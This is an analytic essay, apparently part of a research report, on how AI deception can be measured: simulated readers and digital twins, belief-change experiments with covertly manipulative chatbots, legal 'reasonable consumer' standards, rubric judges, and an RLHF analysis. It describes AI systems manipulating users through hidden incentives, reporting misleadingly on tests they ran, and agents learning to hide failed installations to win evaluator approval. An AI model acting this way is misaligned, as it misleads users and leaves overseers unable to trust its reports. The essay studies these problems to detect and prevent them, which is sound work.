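These scores look less impressive compared with what a model can achieve without knowing anything about the person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 further studies, and 1,784 did. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. Each person's digital twin, running on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

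The researchers measured individual accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| What the model knew about the person | Individual accuracy | Correlation across people |
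|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers made no detectable difference to accuracy once the model had the demographic facts. They helped it rank people, but the correlation was weak, at 0.2. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.232.

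The twins were more useful for averages. Their average answer differed from the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error an auditor would expect from asking eight to ten randomly chosen people. But on 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's, and they were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.

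Too little variety among simulated people is a serious fault in a test for deception. Suppose half of all programmers are trusting readers, who end up at 0.95 after the assistant's report, and half are wary readers, who stay at 0.5. A simulation that puts everyone at 0.725 gets the average right. It is wrong by 0.225 about every individual, yet its individual accuracy is 0.775, higher than that of the twins. It would also satisfy a guarantee that no reader's credence in a falsehood exceeds 0.8, although half the real programmers exceed that limit.

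The way researchers calculate a correlation can hide the same fault. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes correlations across people for a single question from correlations across questions for a single person. Twins that always gave the national average would do well on correlations across questions, because some statements are popular with nearly everyone, even though their answers would be the same for every person. Park's team calculated their correlations across questions, and Peng and colleagues note that the resulting figure was much higher than their own.

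Some of the twins' errors would affect an audit. They tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong, so a simulated programmer might notice, when a real one wouldn't, that "the tests I ran" needn't mean all the tests. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their counterparts were, which suggests they might also trust an AI assistant too readily. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a guarantee based on them would protect some users better than others.

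The twins may also have memorized famous experiments. They showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic version of the test but not in a new one. An auditor who validated simulated readers on well-known examples of misleading language could therefore overestimate how well the simulations would respond to a sentence nobody had studied.

Twins could still supplement a survey of real people. If an auditor has answers from 100 people and can query their twins and the twins of many other people, the twins' answers can reduce the random error in the estimated average. If the twins' answers have a correlation of *r* with the people's answers, the variance falls by at most a fraction *r*². At a correlation of 0.2 that is 4%, about the same as surveying four more people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that a twin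 has to predict enough of the variation between people to justify its cost. The study tested twins on existing data, so it doesn't show that they would predict responses to a new intervention, such as any new report from an assistant.

### Predicting what people do

Centaur's supporters point to how well it matches people's choices across a broad range of experiments. Its critics mostly accept the match but dispute what follows from it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that if researchers compared only outputs, a system that thinks as people do would get the same score as one that doesn't. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour rather than cognition, and could probably be fitted to any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people had produced it.

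An auditor doesn't need a theory of the mind and might accept a model that predicted accurately for unknown reasons. The objection still matters because a model that has learned regularities in old experiments may fail on new ones. When Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur instead of GPT, the twins did worse. The researchers suggest the cause may have been Centaur's older Llama base model, their formatting or the unfamiliar questions, so this isn't a clean test of Centaur. Also, a model trained on choices predicts choices rather than beliefs, and a programmer with a deadline may ship the module whatever she believes about it.

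Developers already use simulated people to test AI agents. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase, and the agent has to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces the simulated customers with people but keeps the agent and the scoring the same, so any difference in results comes from the customers. The customers also judge the agent afterwards. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for real ones.

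τ-bench wouldn't test for deception even if its simulated customer were perfect, because it scores only the final database and the text of the agent's replies. An agent succeeds if the database is correct and a text search finds the required information in its replies. It could pass after writing "Most refunds arrive at once, though some take 30 days" to a customer whose refund would take 30 days, even if she left expecting her money that afternoon.

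### How a belief changes after a message

Defining deception requires predicting what someone will believe after reading a particular message. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) notes that most research has instead tested simulated respondents on fixed opinions and survey answers. A model could reproduce everyone's opinions perfectly and still mispredict what would change them.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested belief change directly. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each person read three Reddit comments on each topic, gave their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models simulated each participant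 from their demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and initial view.

Five of the six models showed no significant bias in one direction, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in such a test. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference from people, at 0.01 points, yet it was wrong about individuals by 0.82 points on average, the second-largest error of the six. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, was wrong by 0.64 points.

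The models also changed their minds in a different way. People more often kept their original view, but those who moved tended to move further. A simulation with many small changes and few large ones would understate how badly a message misleads the people it does mislead. (The opposite error is also easy to make. A rule that nobody ever changes their mind would be exactly right about everyone who kept their view, and it would never detect deception.)

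The models failed to predict which comments people found convincing. The correlation between a model's ranking and the person's was between -0.04 and 0.02, which is no better than chance. This is discouraging for auditors, who would often want to know which of two wordings is more misleading. Some models also reacted to wording that made little difference to people. Support for a basic income fell by 0.54 points among Gemini's simulated participants if the survey question was whether everyone should receive one, but by only 0.05 if it was about the opposite claim. Among real participants, support fell by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively.

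The most useful information was the person's initial view. Removing the demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference, but when the models had to predict the initial view too, all six gave biased predictions of the final view. An auditor would therefore have to find out what the programmer believed before she read the report, and asking her could change how she read it. Pohl and colleagues expect errors to build up over a long conversation, because each simulated belief becomes the starting point for the next. They call this simulation drift, though they tested only a single step.

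*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) followed people through longer conversations. GPT-5 argued against each person's initial view of a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid", and the person rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after every message. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants shifted by about 0.23 on average, but they fell into two groups, neither of which was close to that average. One group of 44 people barely moved, shifting by an average of 0.04. The other 40 people shifted by an average of 0.44, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back.

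The researchers then built three simulated targets. The first was an ordinary language model playing a person. The second was a language model whose prompt also described how the relevant beliefs were connected. The third used a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with a probability for each. In this third target, a language model broke every message into separate arguments, a fixed rule adjusted the probabilities, and the language model wrote the target's reply.

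GPT-5.4 read the conversations and rated how human the targets seemed, giving 81 out of 100 to the Bayesian target, 80 to real people and about 64 to the other two simulations. The difference between the simulations almost disappeared when the researchers compared the targets' beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian target and 0.145 for both of the others, compared with 0.151 when the researchers used one person to predict another. This comparison involved only 76 people and one claim, and the researchers treat it as a pilot.

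One persuader in the study only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". The two simpler targets changed their beliefs more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, a target's belief about internet censorship rose from 0.03 to 0.92 after repetition, though it had hardly changed when GPT-5 argued the same side. Repetition ranked first or second among six persuaders against these targets, but last against the Bayesian target. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant by choosing a different simulation. All the human participants talked to GPT-5, so the study doesn't show how people respond to repetition, but very few would change their beliefs as much as the target did in the censorship example.

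Both studies mostly used opinion questions, on which nobody's final belief was clearly false. People may be easier to predict when they read a factual report about a module, but that would need testing.

### Measuring deception with a simulated listener

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated listener to measure deception. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs, whereas the 2024 paper that defined deception by the listener's regret required researchers to specify them.

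Two language models talk to each other. One may deceive, and the other isn't told to suspect it. Depending on the scenario, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy, a charity worker asks for a donation, or two players bargain over books, hats and balls. The house, the diet and the charity each have five facts, such as whether the house has a garage. After every message from the speaker, a language model estimates which of these facts the listener believes.

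The study's main measure is belief misalignment:

Belief misalignment = (listener's distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) ÷ number of messages from the speaker

The distance is the sum of the gaps between the listener's beliefs and the truth over all the facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A positive misalignment means the conversation left the listener further from the truth. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer first assumes that a house has all five desirable features, but it has no garage or basement. An honest seller corrects both mistakes. The distance falls from 2 to 0 over three measurements, so the misalignment is -0.67.

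The abstract mentions five established metrics for comparison, but the paper defines only four. To see which metric best matched human judgments, the researchers had 20 people rate 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness from 1 to 5.

| Metric | What a language model estimates | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Whether each message is deceptive | 0.672 |
| Deception rating | How deceptive each message is, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
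| Falsehood count | Whether each message gives false information | 0.609 |
| Deceptive regret | How far each message moves the listener's beliefs, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener ends up | 0.788 |

Deceptive regret is flawed because it gives the honest seller a high score for correcting the buyer's mistakes. Belief misalignment avoids this and can detect a misleading conversation in which every sentence is true. But its correlation of 0.788 is only slightly higher than that of deceptive regret, and with 60 conversations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.67 to 0.87.

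These ratings are the only part of the study that came from people. The raters were onlookers, and nobody in the buyer's place reported what they believed about the house. So the correlation is evidence that the score tracks what people call deceptive, but the buyer's beliefs are still estimates from a single model.

A language model's guesses about what a listener believes can be strange. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would overstate deception if the listener read too much into minor cues, but they say their listener avoids this problem because it is rational. One of their examples casts doubt on this. A charity worker talks about a planned kitchen in Kenya and doesn't mention that the charity lacks a large team and hasn't yet helped 100 children. The misalignment is 0.25, which the researchers attribute to these omissions. But the simulated donor already believed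 that the charity had a large team and had helped 100 children before the conversation began, so these false beliefs added nothing to the score. The whole increase came from the donor ceasing to believe in the planned kitchen, which the worker had mentioned in almost every message, and starting to believe that the charity was new and had high administrative costs, although the worker had said nothing about administrative costs.

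A real donor would probably have kept believing in the kitchen. She might also have kept her two false beliefs because the worker never corrected them, which Chisholm and Feehan would count as deception. The formula gives no weight to false beliefs that don't change. The doubtful estimate of the listener's beliefs still produced a verdict that a human reader might well agree with, so a good correlation with human ratings wouldn't have exposed the error.

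The study's best-known result is that language models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns, even without instructions to do so. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated this figure, but it matches the average of the deception counts for the four tasks (0.364, 0.124, 0.170 and 0.395). If so, the figure is the share of messages that a language model labeled deceptive, and it doesn't depend on the listener's beliefs. Only the 60 rated conversations connect it to human judgment.

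The researchers also trained a small Llama model to play the seller, using reinforcement learning that rewarded low belief misalignment. In new conversations about houses, its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version, which is the reported 77.6% reduction. Its average task reward also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. Training on a filtered set of example conversations reduced misalignment only to 0.25 but kept the task reward at 0.52.

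The percentage is hard to interpret because the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, scores for the house task generally ranged from -1 to 0.5. If they mapped this range onto the new scale, a conversation that left the buyer's beliefs no more or less accurate would score 0.67. If they used the formula's theoretical range, which is symmetrical around zero, the same conversation would score 0.5. In either case, a score of 0.49 wouldn't mean that the standard model had left buyers further from the truth on average. The trained seller would be more informative, but it wouldn't have removed 77.6% of buyers' false beliefs.

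A language model estimated the buyer's beliefs for both the training reward and the test in this comparison, which involved no people. A seller that had learned to exploit that model's errors could therefore have scored just as well. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's scores as a seller give some sign that these errors matter. It scored 0.68 with no special instructions, 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. The researchers suggest that safety training overrides the instruction to lie, and that a model told to be honest may add too many caveats. Another possible explanation is that the simulated buyer misjudges what sellers' messages convey. Researchers could test this by showing the messages to people and asking them the same five questions about the house.

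## Testing on people, and the law's reasonable person

A developer who doesn't trust a simulated reader can show the assistant's messages to real people and measure what they believe afterwards. The developer could also use the legal standard of how a reasonable person would understand a message. These approaches don't require a formula for computing beliefs, but they still rely on assumptions about people, because the developer wants to protect users who never took part in an experiment and may not match a court's idea of a reasonable person.

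### How a belief-change experiment works

Suppose an auditor deliberately breaks a software module and recruits 400 programmers. Each programmer states their credence that the module works. The auditor then randomly assigns half of them to talk to the assistant under test and the other half, the control group, to talk to a different assistant that discusses software without mentioning the module. Everyone then states their credence again. If the average rises from 0.50 to 0.80 in the tested group and from 0.50 to 0.58 in the control group, the assistant's estimated effect is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22.

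The control group is necessary because people's answers can also change for other reasons. They may have thought more about the question, or their first answer may have been unusually low for them. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so these influences should affect both equally. The estimated effect also depends on what the control assistant says. If it had listed the failing tests, credences in the control group would have fallen and the estimated effect would have been larger.

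Experiments of this kind mislead some participants, so researchers debrief them at the end by telling them what was false or hidden and why. Review boards generally expect this when a study involves deception. A debriefing can be a page of text, but some researchers also check that participants understood it.

### Experiments with hidden incentives

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 people in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot that secretly promoted a harmful belief, for example by nudging someone who asked about money towards risky investments. For roughly half of them, chosen at random, an interface called DISARM labelled the chatbot's manipulative tactics and named the hidden incentive. Belief in the harmful statement rose by an average of 15.3 points out of 100 without the labels and 3.3 points with them, a reported 78%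 reduction.

Both groups talked to the same manipulative chatbot, so the experiment measured the effect of the labels, not of the manipulation. The participants also chose from topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate the same topic again. If ratings would have risen by 3.3 points after a neutral conversation, the labels removed all of the manipulation's effect instead of 78% of it. The 12-point gap between the groups doesn't depend on how much ratings would have risen anyway, but some of it may come from people who had just read that the chatbot was manipulating them and didn't want to admit that it had changed their minds.

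An earlier experiment did include conversations without manipulation. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o about everyday matters, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six conditions the chatbot had a hidden incentive, harmful in two and meant to benefit the user in the other two. A harmful incentive doubled the odds that a person moved towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). If 30% of people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would raise the figure to about 46%.

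Shen and colleagues also report an average change of 15.7 points. This figure does not measure the effect of manipulation, because it covers all six conditions and counts a fall of 15 points the same as a rise of 15. Their standardised effect size of 0.148 suggests that rises and falls mostly cancelled out, leaving an average rise of about 3 points.

AI companies run such experiments too. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to a version with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, while others talked to one with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive. Instead of talking to the model, the control group turned over cards that also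 argued for one side, so the studies compared one-sided chatbots with one-sided text.

In finance, both chatbots changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did. In health, the chatbot with no instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief people already leaned towards. The researchers also measured actions, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to invest it or to try a food supplement.

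The result for beliefs depends partly on how the researchers counted changes. For people who started out opposed to the chatbot's goal, they counted a change only if the rating crossed the midpoint of 50. A move from 51 to 49 therefore counted as a change in belief, but a move from 90 to 55 did not. A developer whose guarantee limits how far a person's credence may move would need the ratings themselves.

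### Manipulative wording and its effects

Counts of manipulative phrases don't seem to predict what people will believe, though counting them would be much cheaper than recruiting people. Gemini used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies about public policy when instructed to, and in 8.8% when it only had a hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions in how often people changed their beliefs on these topics. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less successful.

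Shen and colleagues scored all their conversations on nine measures taken from earlier work on detecting manipulation. Eight had no significant relationship with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. The test is partly unfair, because we shouldn't expect a detector of harmful manipulation to predict changes in the opposite direction, which the researchers also counted.

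They then gave four language models the conversations and each person's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final one. GPT-4o did best, with a correlation of 0.46 between predicted and actual changes. Its predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change for everyone would have been off by 15.7 points, the average size of the changes. The other three models did about as badly as this baseline or worse.

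Users' replies are also a poor guide to what they believe. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from people who saw the DISARM labels, and only 4.6% of the messages challenged the chatbot's motives. People who went along with the chatbot more often tended to move further towards its goal, but the correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in belief change. An auditor who read a transcript with no objections in it would therefore have learned little about what the user believed.

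The labels came from the chatbot's plan, which named the tactic the chatbot was about to use. The researchers had tried to identify tactics from the text, but two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with either. A company using such an interface on another company's chatbot wouldn't have access to the plan.

### What experiments on people miss

All three teams measured beliefs right after the conversation, so they could not detect effects that build up over months of use. Longer studies would help, but debriefing limits what they can show. Once researchers have told participants the truth, they can't find out how long a false belief would have lasted uncorrected, and delaying the debriefing would leave people misled for months. Debriefing also may not undo the harm. After revealing the chatbot's goal, Smith and colleagues asked people to judge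 its advice again, and the ratings fell, but they didn't ask people to rate the original belief again.

Experiments also tend to miss unusual users. If a message badly misleads one person in a thousand, a random sample of 488 has about a 61% chance of including no such person. The samples aren't random, since most participants sign up for paid online studies. Results from one country also may not hold in another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US.

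Nobody can test a message that the assistant hasn't written yet. An auditor could test a thousand reports and find them harmless, but the next update might change how the assistant writes. To extend the result to new reports, the auditor has to decide which messages count as similar and assume that similar messages have similar effects, which is already a rough model of how people respond to messages.

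Finally, an experiment can show that people moved towards a falsehood only if the researchers know what is true. Shen and colleagues asked about statements such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support", which have no agreed answer. DeepMind's investment funds and food supplements were fictitious, so it isn't clear what a correct preference between them would be. These experiments measured influence, which is only part of deception. Researchers can't use a scoring rule to pay for accuracy on such questions, because they have no established answer to score against. They could compare people's answers with what others conclude under Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, but that would cost much more. The experiment with the broken module avoids the problem because the auditor broke the module and so knows the truth, but people often consult an assistant because they can't easily find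 the answer themselves.

### The reasonable consumer

Regulators have long had to judge advertisements without knowing what each customer believed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, set out its test in the *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled.

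The reasonable consumer is a model of a person, and the FTC decides what she is like. She may read only the headline, so accurate small print doesn't always excuse a misleading headline. She doesn't think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, an example the FTC's statement takes from a 1963 case. If a company aims its message at a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group, so it would judge a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know.

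An assistant sold to programmers would presumably have to avoid misleading a reasonable programmer. She might take "All the tests I ran passed" to mean that all 40 tests ran, or she might notice that some may not have run. The FTC can treat both readings as reasonable, and a company is liable if either is false. This standard is stricter than one based on a single typical reader, but it still excludes readings that the FTC considers foolish.

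True statements can fail the test. Kraft advertised that each of its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk. It did use that much, but the milk lost about 30% of its calcium in processing. The FTC concluded that the advertisements misled people about how much calcium a slice contained. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the decision and ruled that the FTC could identify an implied claim like this by reading the advertisements, without a consumer survey.

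When the meaning is less obvious, surveys can serve as evidence. A typical survey shows one group the disputed advertisement and another group a version without the disputed claim, then asks both what the advertisement communicated. Suppose 45% of programmers who read the assistant's sentence say it means that all the tests ran, compared with 20% of those who read "I ran 3 of the 40 tests and those passed". The 20% may have been guessing or skimming, so the difference of 25 percentage points is an estimate of the share of people the wording misled about its meaning.

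This resembles a belief-change experiment, but it measures what people think a message claims, not whether they believe it. The wary programmer might say the sentence was meant to suggest a full test but keep her credence at 0.5. She would count towards the 25 points even though the assistant hadn't deceived her.

A survey also can't determine how many misled people are too many. Under the 1983 statement, misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough to count as deception. In a 1973 case about Firestone tyres, an appeals court thought that 10% or 15% of the public was enough. A developer who promised that no more than 1% of users would be misled would set a much stricter limit.

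The FTC's model of the consumer has also changed. In 1944 a court let it ban the name "Rejuvenescence" for a face cream, reasoning that the law protects credulous people as well as experts. The 1983 statement replaced that standard with the reasonable consumer, and two commissioners objected that this would make deception harder to prove. The FTC had changed its view of whose mistakes a company should answer for, though people hadn't necessarily become harder to fool.

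### The average consumer and Article 5

European Union law uses the average consumer as its standard, whom the Court of Justice describes as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, national judges have to use their own judgement about how such a person would typically react, and the test is not statistical. If a practice foreseeably affects only an identifiable group who are vulnerable because of their age, infirmity or credulity, judges consider an average member of that group.

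In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), an Italian court asked whether the legal standard of the average consumer should reflect what psychologists have learned about the limits of human reasoning. Compass Banca had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Italy's competition authority considered this an aggressive practice, partly because the presentation might lead people to assume they couldn't get the loan without the insurance.

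In its judgment of November 2024, the Court of Justice kept its definition of the average consumer but accepted that cognitive biases can impair her decisions. Before treating a practice that might trigger a bias as unlawful, an authority must still show that, in the particular circumstances, the practice could substantially distort the behaviour of someone reasonably well informed and careful. The judgment doesn't specify how strong the average consumer's biases are, so a developer couldn't use it to calculate whether her confidence would be 0.6 or 0.95 after reading the assistant's report.

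Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

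Applying the article therefore requires predicting what people would otherwise have decided and judging what counts as an informed decision. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban draw on consumer law to explain material distortion, and so refer to how the average consumer would react. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the article means.

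Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised a draft of the ban for leaving its main terms undefined. They proposed that a decision is informed if the person understands it, has accurate information, isn't being manipulated and knows how AI is influencing them. The condition about manipulation seems circular, because the article identifies the manipulation it forbids by the loss of informed decision-making. Franklin and colleagues also wanted the ban to cover changes in people's preferences, since a system might alter what someone wants long before they act on it. The adopted article refers only to behaviour.

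The requirement of significant harm excludes many ordinary deceptions. The ban probably wouldn't apply if the assistant's report led the programmer to ship a broken photo filter, but it might if the module controlled a hospital's drug pumps. Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller effects because researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment. Experiments are therefore least able to test the cases the article is meant to prevent.

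### A written rubric instead of a person

A developer could also write a detailed definition of misrepresentation and have a language model apply it to transcripts. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft that does this. In the paper's test of deception, another language model played the user in 120 conversations with GPT-5.5. A judge model then checked each transcript against ten criteria, including faults such as inventing a source or falsely claiming to have run code, and good practices such as admitting uncertainty.

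Under the rubric, a judge compares the system's statements with a reference basis, the set of facts, documents and tool outputs that the auditor has designated as true. The judge does not consider what the system intended or believed. If the system wrote "All 40 tests passed" after running 3, the judge could tell from the log that the statement was false, without considering who read the statement.

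The rubric still depends on the reader, because it counts a misrepresentation only if it is material, meaning that correcting it would plausibly make a real difference to what a user understands, relies on or decides. The criterion for misleading omissions also requires a false impression. To apply either criterion to "All the tests I ran passed", the judge has to imagine a programmer and work out what she would conclude. The rubric doesn't specify what that programmer knows or expects, so different judges may imagine different ones.

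Fogliato and colleagues had three judges score conversations with three systems. The table shows the percentage of conversations that each judge considered compliant.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 tested | Opus-4.7 tested | Grok-4.3 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus-4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok-4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

The judges in each column scored the same transcripts, so the differences within a column come from the judges. The choice of judge also changes which system looks most honest. Even when two judges gave GPT-5.5 similar scores, 82% and 80%, they mostly objected to different conversations. At least one of them objected to 36 of the 120 conversations, but both objected to only 10. As judges, Opus-4.7 objected more often when the system gave way slightly to user pressure, and GPT-5.5 objected more often to literal errors.

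Other choices had effects of a similar size. With GPT-5.5 as both the system and the judge, the rate was about 80% if the judge could object on any plausible evidence and above 90% if it needed unambiguous evidence. Replacing the simulated user also raised the rate above 90%. Repeating the conversations without changing these choices gave rates between 82% and 87%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the larger differences.

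The number of criteria also affects the score, because a conversation fails if it violates any one of them. Suppose a judge wrongly objects 2% of the time on each criterion, all ten criteria apply, and the errors are independent. A perfectly honest system would pass only 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of its conversations. Splitting the criteria more finely would lower its score even if its behaviour stayed the same.

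A more prescriptive rubric would probably make the judges agree more. The developer could add a rule that "All the tests I ran passed" implies a full test unless the report gives the number of tests. As Fogliato and colleagues observe, such agreement would reflect the choices written into the rubric. The judges would all object to the sentence because the developer had decided how programmers read it, even if most programmers turned out to be wary.

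## What feedback reveals when the model of the evaluator is right, nearly right or wrong

A written rule about how programmers read reports is a human model, and it can be right, slightly wrong or badly wrong. Lang and colleagues examine what each case means for RLHF, where the human model describes the evaluators whose feedback trains the system. The developer infers from the feedback what the evaluators value, then trains the system to provide it. If the developer is wrong about what the evaluators believed, the developer can also misjudge what they want.

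### The belief matrix

In a simple form of RLHF, an evaluator looks at two runs of the system and picks the one she prefers. Researchers usually assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, which means that she tends to pick the run she values more, and does so more reliably when the gap in value is larger. If *G*(*s*) is the total value to her of a run *s*, then

P(she picks *s* over *s*′) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × [*G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′)]))

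where β sets how reliable she is. If β is 1 and she picks one run 73% of the time, she values it by about 1 more than the other. When she sees everything that happened, enough comparisons reveal the gap between every pair of runs. The developer needs nothing else, because adding the same amount to every run doesn't change which one is best.

If she sees only a log, she must judge it by what she thinks probably happened. Lang and colleagues collect these beliefs in a matrix *B*, with a row for each possible log and a column for each possible run. Each entry is the probability she gives that run after seeing that log, so every row sums to 1. Multiplying *B* by the list of values *G* gives *B*·*G*, the average value she expects from each log. Her choices depend only on these averages.

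### When the developer ignores the evaluator's beliefs

In Lang and colleagues' installation example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. It can make the attempt normally or with error messages suppressed. In one version, the evaluator values the possible runs as follows:

- stopping after the drivers: 1
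- installing CUDA successfully: 11
- failing visibly: −4
- failing and hiding it: −5

A log that mentions only the drivers may mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. The evaluator's credence in a hidden failure is *p*_hide, so the log is worth this much to her:

(1 − *p*_hide) × 1 + *p*_hide × (−5) = 1 − 6 × *p*_hide

A visible failure is worth −4 to the evaluator, so hiding a failure looks better to her whenever *p*_hide is below 5/6. Even if she is 80% sure that the silent log conceals a failure, she will reward the agent for concealing it. The threshold falls if she minds concealment more. For example, it would be 0.2 if a hidden failure were worth −24 to her.

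Suppose that *p*_hide is 0.5 and that CUDA installs successfully half the time.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average value | Average value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it trains the agent to maximise the last column, and the agent learns to hide errors.

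The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't look better. A hidden failure is worth −5 and looks worth −2, an error of 3. Hidden failures happen half the time, so the average error is 1.5. Lang and colleagues say a policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if it has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better to the evaluator. Their definition builds on Park and colleagues' and, like it, doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

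A more suspicious evaluator can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and *p*_hide is 0.9. Stopping is then best, with a true value of 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4 because she suspects that the agent tried and hid the failure. A visible attempt is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly. Training therefore produces an agent that attempts an installation it will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The evaluator underestimates the agent less, but she gets a true value of −2.5 instead of 1.

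No level of suspicion by the evaluator fixes this example. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below a third, stopping is best, but hiding errors always looks better to the evaluator. This is because an agent that stops always leaves the ambiguous log, while one that hides errors leaves it only when the installation fails.

The paper's main theorem shows that failures of this kind always take one of these two forms, or both. It assumes that the same run always produces the same log. The argument starts from an identity:

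how good a policy looks = how good it is + average overestimation − average underestimation

Suppose training settles on a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't, while a truly best policy looks worse. The trained policy's overestimation minus its underestimation must then be larger than the best policy's. So the trained policy must have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

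The problem would disappear if she knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, as the Bayesian receiver does. If she knew that it always tried CUDA and always hid failures, she would value the silent log at −5 and the agent would gain nothing by hiding them. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

### When the developer knows the beliefs exactly

A developer who knew *B* could correct for it by looking for values that, combined with the evaluator's beliefs, explain her choices. But more than one set of values may explain them. If two runs always leave the same log, the developer can infer from her choices only the average of the two runs' values to her, weighted by how likely she thinks each run is. Raising one run's value and lowering the other's by the right amount would leave every choice the same.

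This happens in the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely and values success at 10 either way, on top of the 1 for the drivers. She would give the same feedback if she valued success at 20 with errors suppressed and at 0 without. A developer who inferred the second set of values would train the agent to suppress errors, despite having the right model of her beliefs.

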